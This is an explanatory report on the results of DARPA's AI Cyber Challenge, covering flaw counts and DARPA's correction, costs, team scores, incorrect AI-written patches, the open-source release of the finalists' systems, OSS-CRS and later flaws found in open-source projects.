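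Google also held a hacking competition with Airbus at DEF CON that year, separate from its support for AIxCC. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) describes the Airbus competition as an event for people working together with AI, whereas AIxCC's systems had to work alone.

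## The results, their release as open source and later use

In the 2024 semifinal, the competing systems together found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. In the 2025 final, the seven remaining systems found 54 of 63 and patched 43. According to DARPA, the finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
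| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

Most of the improvement was in finding flaws. The share of the flaws they found that the systems also repaired rose only from 68% to 80%.

The finalists also had six or twelve hours per project instead of four, about nine times as much money for AI models, and access to newer models. However, the semifinal total combines the results of about 40 systems, compared with only seven in the final. Nobody has worked out how much of the gain came from the teams' engineering and how much from the models.

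### DARPA's correction

On results day, AIxCC slides listed 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA later cut the number to 63 after a "further review" but did not explain why it removed seven. The number of flaws found (54) and patched (43) did not change, so the smaller total raised the percentages to 86% and 68%.

DARPA's corrected announcement still mistakenly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

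The announcement also says that the finalists did about equally well in C and Java. But the flaw-by-flaw results in the study by Zhang and colleagues imply that the systems found at least 36 of the 40 C flaws (90%) and at most 18 of the 23 Java flaws (78%).

Nine planted flaws went undetected by every system. Two were in curl, where an input had to go through several transformations before it could trigger the flaw. In one case a system had to encrypt the input and then encode the result as text, and the language models made mistakes in these steps. Several others were in PDFBox, where a single harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer hit one of the shallow hangs, it kept hitting it and never reached the deeper flaws.

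### What the $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The comparison makes the systems look too cheap, because a bounty pays for a whole flaw and a task was much smaller. According to the results-day slides, the seven systems spent about $359,000 in total, which would cover about 2,360 tasks at $152 each. That total works out to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, or $8,300 for each one patched. A single user would probably pay less, since all seven systems were searching for the same flaws.

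### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 on results day, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste gives the number as 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the reports to the projects' maintainers.

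None of the three sources explains why the counts differ. DARPA published its count first, after the organizers had spent only a few weeks reviewing the submissions, so the later counts probably include findings that the organizers had not yet confirmed. OSTIF counted "issues" that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics could reproduce, and two of those may come from the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 25 is the best count of distinct flaws, because they had the contest's full database.

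Some of the findings didn't need a repair. Some projects had already changed the affected code by the time Ada Logics tested it, and OSS-Fuzz had found one of the flaws before the contest did. Other findings were not security flaws by the project's own standards. For example, Apache POI is a Java library for Office files, and its maintainers warn users to expect any type of exception (a Java error) when it processes a document, so they don't consider an exception alone a security flaw. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything.

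### Why the scores are a poor guide to ability

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Much of the gap arose because the other two teams' systems broke down. Trail of Bits stopped scoring after the third phase of the round and Theori after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven.

The lower places are even harder to interpret. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs of vulnerability, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. But a bug in how its system submitted patches left it with 14.2 points for patching, compared with Team Atlanta's 171, and it finished sixth. Lacrosse came last after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory. Team Atlanta's winning system also failed on every Apache POI challenge without reporting an error.

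Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of penalties for wrong submissions. Before penalties, Theori led with about 227 points to 220, but it then lost 16.3 points while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Losing second place cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

So a high score shows that a system worked, but a low one may show only that it crashed.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

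About 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta and 21% of those from Trail of Bits, two of the more accurate teams, were wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, though it filtered them strictly before submitting any. More than two-thirds of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's patches were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

A wrong patch can be hard to spot. A flaw planted in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives, let a link inside an archive point to files outside the destination folder. The correct patch checks where each link leads and doesn't otherwise change it. In a laboratory test, an AI agent instead converted relative links, which give a location starting from the current folder, to absolute links, which give the full path. This blocked the attack and passed the tests, but the links would break if a user moved the unpacked folder.

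That test, also by Zhang and colleagues, used two agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and a simple patching program from Team Atlanta's system. For each flaw, both agents received an input that triggered it. Experts read the patches that had passed every automated check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. The best finalists did better, probably because they tested each patch against several crashing inputs or had a model criticize it. But the two agents correctly repaired nine of the 20 flaws that no finalist had patched, so difficulty doesn't explain all of the finalists' failures.

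Incorrect patches remained a problem after the contest. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta members reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong. All the wrong patches had passed the automated checks, so maintainers still have to read AI-written patches themselves.

### What the teams had to release

The rules required teams to publish their systems under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. David Wheeler of OpenSSF wrote on an Openwall mailing list (2024) that this applied to teams that accepted prize money or competed in the final. All seven finalists therefore had to comply, but a team that won neither prize money nor a place in the final could keep its code private.

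The open-source rule applied to the systems the teams had built but could not cover Gemini, Claude or OpenAI's commercial models, so anyone who downloads one of the systems still has to pay for the models it uses.

DARPA published the release in stages:

- On 8 August 2025, Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits released their systems. The organizers also released SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses.
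- Fuzzing Brain was due to follow on 10 August, and 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse on 24 August.
- The organizers planned to release the challenges, the contest's infrastructure, its data and its telemetry (the systems' activity records) in October 2025, once maintainers had heard about the real flaws.

DARPA has since confirmed that all seven systems are public. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the semifinal and final versions of each. It also offers the challenges, the infrastructure and the program that calculated scores in the final.

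The archive does not list the telemetry, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the competition data were still awaiting DARPA's official release. Outsiders can read the systems' code and rerun the challenges, but without the telemetry they can't fully check why a system broke down in the final.

The archive doesn't name the systems' licences either. The final's rulebook, DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025), includes the MIT License as an appendix. This approved licence lets anyone reuse the code, even in a product for sale. The organizers probably suggested it, but that doesn't establish which licence each team used.

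### Getting the systems to run again

The published code is hard to use. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, needs more than 20 virtual machines on Azure and 42 terabytes of storage. It also depends on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams".

That was too harsh on some of the systems. Trail of Bits had already offered a version for an ordinary laptop, with AI costs that a single project could afford, in *Buttercup is now open source* (2025). Chin and colleagues list local versions or instructions for four of the seven systems. Most of them belonged to Team Atlanta, and they had their own replacement for the contest's infrastructure, OSS-CRS, to promote. By August 2026, they wrote in their summary at USENIX (2026) that "the majority" of the systems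 were unusable.

OSS-CRS runs the contest's systems on one machine. A user picks a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and writes one settings file that sets each system's share of the processor and memory and its spending limit for AI models. The systems put their test inputs, proofs and patches in a shared folder, so one team's system can find a crash and another team's can repair it. The original programs could not work together this way without extensive rewriting.

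Each of three bug-finding parts of Atlantis took about one to four working days to move to OSS-CRS. Chin and colleagues then tried them on eight projects, for up to 24 hours each, with a model budget of $50 per run. Team Atlanta had spent $29,400 on models in the final.

In March 2026 they reported ten new flaws from this trial, three of them serious. Maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet replied about the other six. The August summary lists seven flaws, one of them serious, in six projects, with no explanation for the change. Maintainers may have rejected some reports still open in March. Either way, the trial showed that a much smaller setup could still find real flaws.

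OpenSSF took over OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the project's developers had by then added the Shellphish, Theori and Fuzzing Brain systems and were working on 42-b3yond-6ug's. By August they had moved parts of every finalist's system to OSS-CRS. Slides in OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS* (2026) describe the original releases as "largely unmaintained".

### Flaws found since the contest

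The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that the extra $1.4 million in prizes was for teams that had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. In practice, teams could earn up to $200,000 each by finding and fixing flaws in important software.

By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and had earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. (It describes a limit of $10,000 per project, but $830,000 is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws, so the limit may have been per flaw.)

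Woeste gives results for individual teams, which probably overlap with the 83. Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of these, and 36 now have fixes in the projects' own code. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP and the U-Boot boot loader. Maintainers have fixed nine and are working on eight more. 42-b3yond-6ug reported 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software.

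These are the best evidence that the systems work outside the contest, because the maintainers had no stake in the result. They are stronger evidence that the systems can find flaws than that they can repair them, since Woeste doesn't say how many of the fixes were patches the systems wrote.

Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slower to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how it would fit their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department on medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system because the software in such devices usually comes without readable source code.

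The finalists say their tools are much cheaper than the AI companies' own. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and get little value from it. That advantage depends on using the same companies' models sparingly, and newer models may be reducing it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in Linux for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The final cost $6,600 per flaw found, but the comparison is rough because that figure included cloud computing and covered different software. Still, it suggests that a security team choosing a tool in late 2026 has less reason to prefer one designed around 2025 models.

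### What reached OSS-Fuzz

In *Hacking for Defenders* (2024), Google promised to integrate the contest's advances into OSS-Fuzz. It does not appear to have announced any tool or technique taken from AIxCC for this purpose.

In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz gained the ability the contest was meant to develop when it began attaching AI-written patches to some reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs. When it finds a crash, it passes the details to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for the cause, writes a patch and tests it. For now, Google's engineers also review each patch before a maintainer sees it.

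The finalists' systems followed much the same steps, but CodeMender is Google's own system, and Kilian and Ingram do not mention AIxCC in their announcement. The resemblance is weak evidence that the finalists' systems influenced CodeMender, because Google had recommended these steps to the competitors in 2024, before most of their systems existed.

Some of the contest's work may have reached OSS-Fuzz in less visible ways. The organizers prepared new projects for it, but the final ran on AIxCC's separate copy of the platform, and material added there would not automatically appear in Google's version. Woeste also reports that teams gave harnesses to some projects before OSTIF had finished checking the real flaws, and thinks this is why several projects had fixed those flaws early. If those projects run the harnesses on OSS-Fuzz, the contest has already improved its testing. Google could also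 have accepted small changes to the code without announcing them.

The clearest link between the contest and OSS-Fuzz came from the winner, Team Atlanta. Its leader, Georgia Tech professor Taesoo Kim, told an OpenSSF podcast that he planned to make the team's system available by integrating it with OSS-Fuzz. OSS-CRS does part of this without being integrated into OSS-Fuzz. Users download Google's project files and can then run the contest's systems on any of more than 1,000 projects, but they have to supply the computer and pay for the models. OSS-Fuzz is free to the projects it tests, so maintainers would gain more if Google ran the systems for them. Google set no deadline for the integration, which could still happen.
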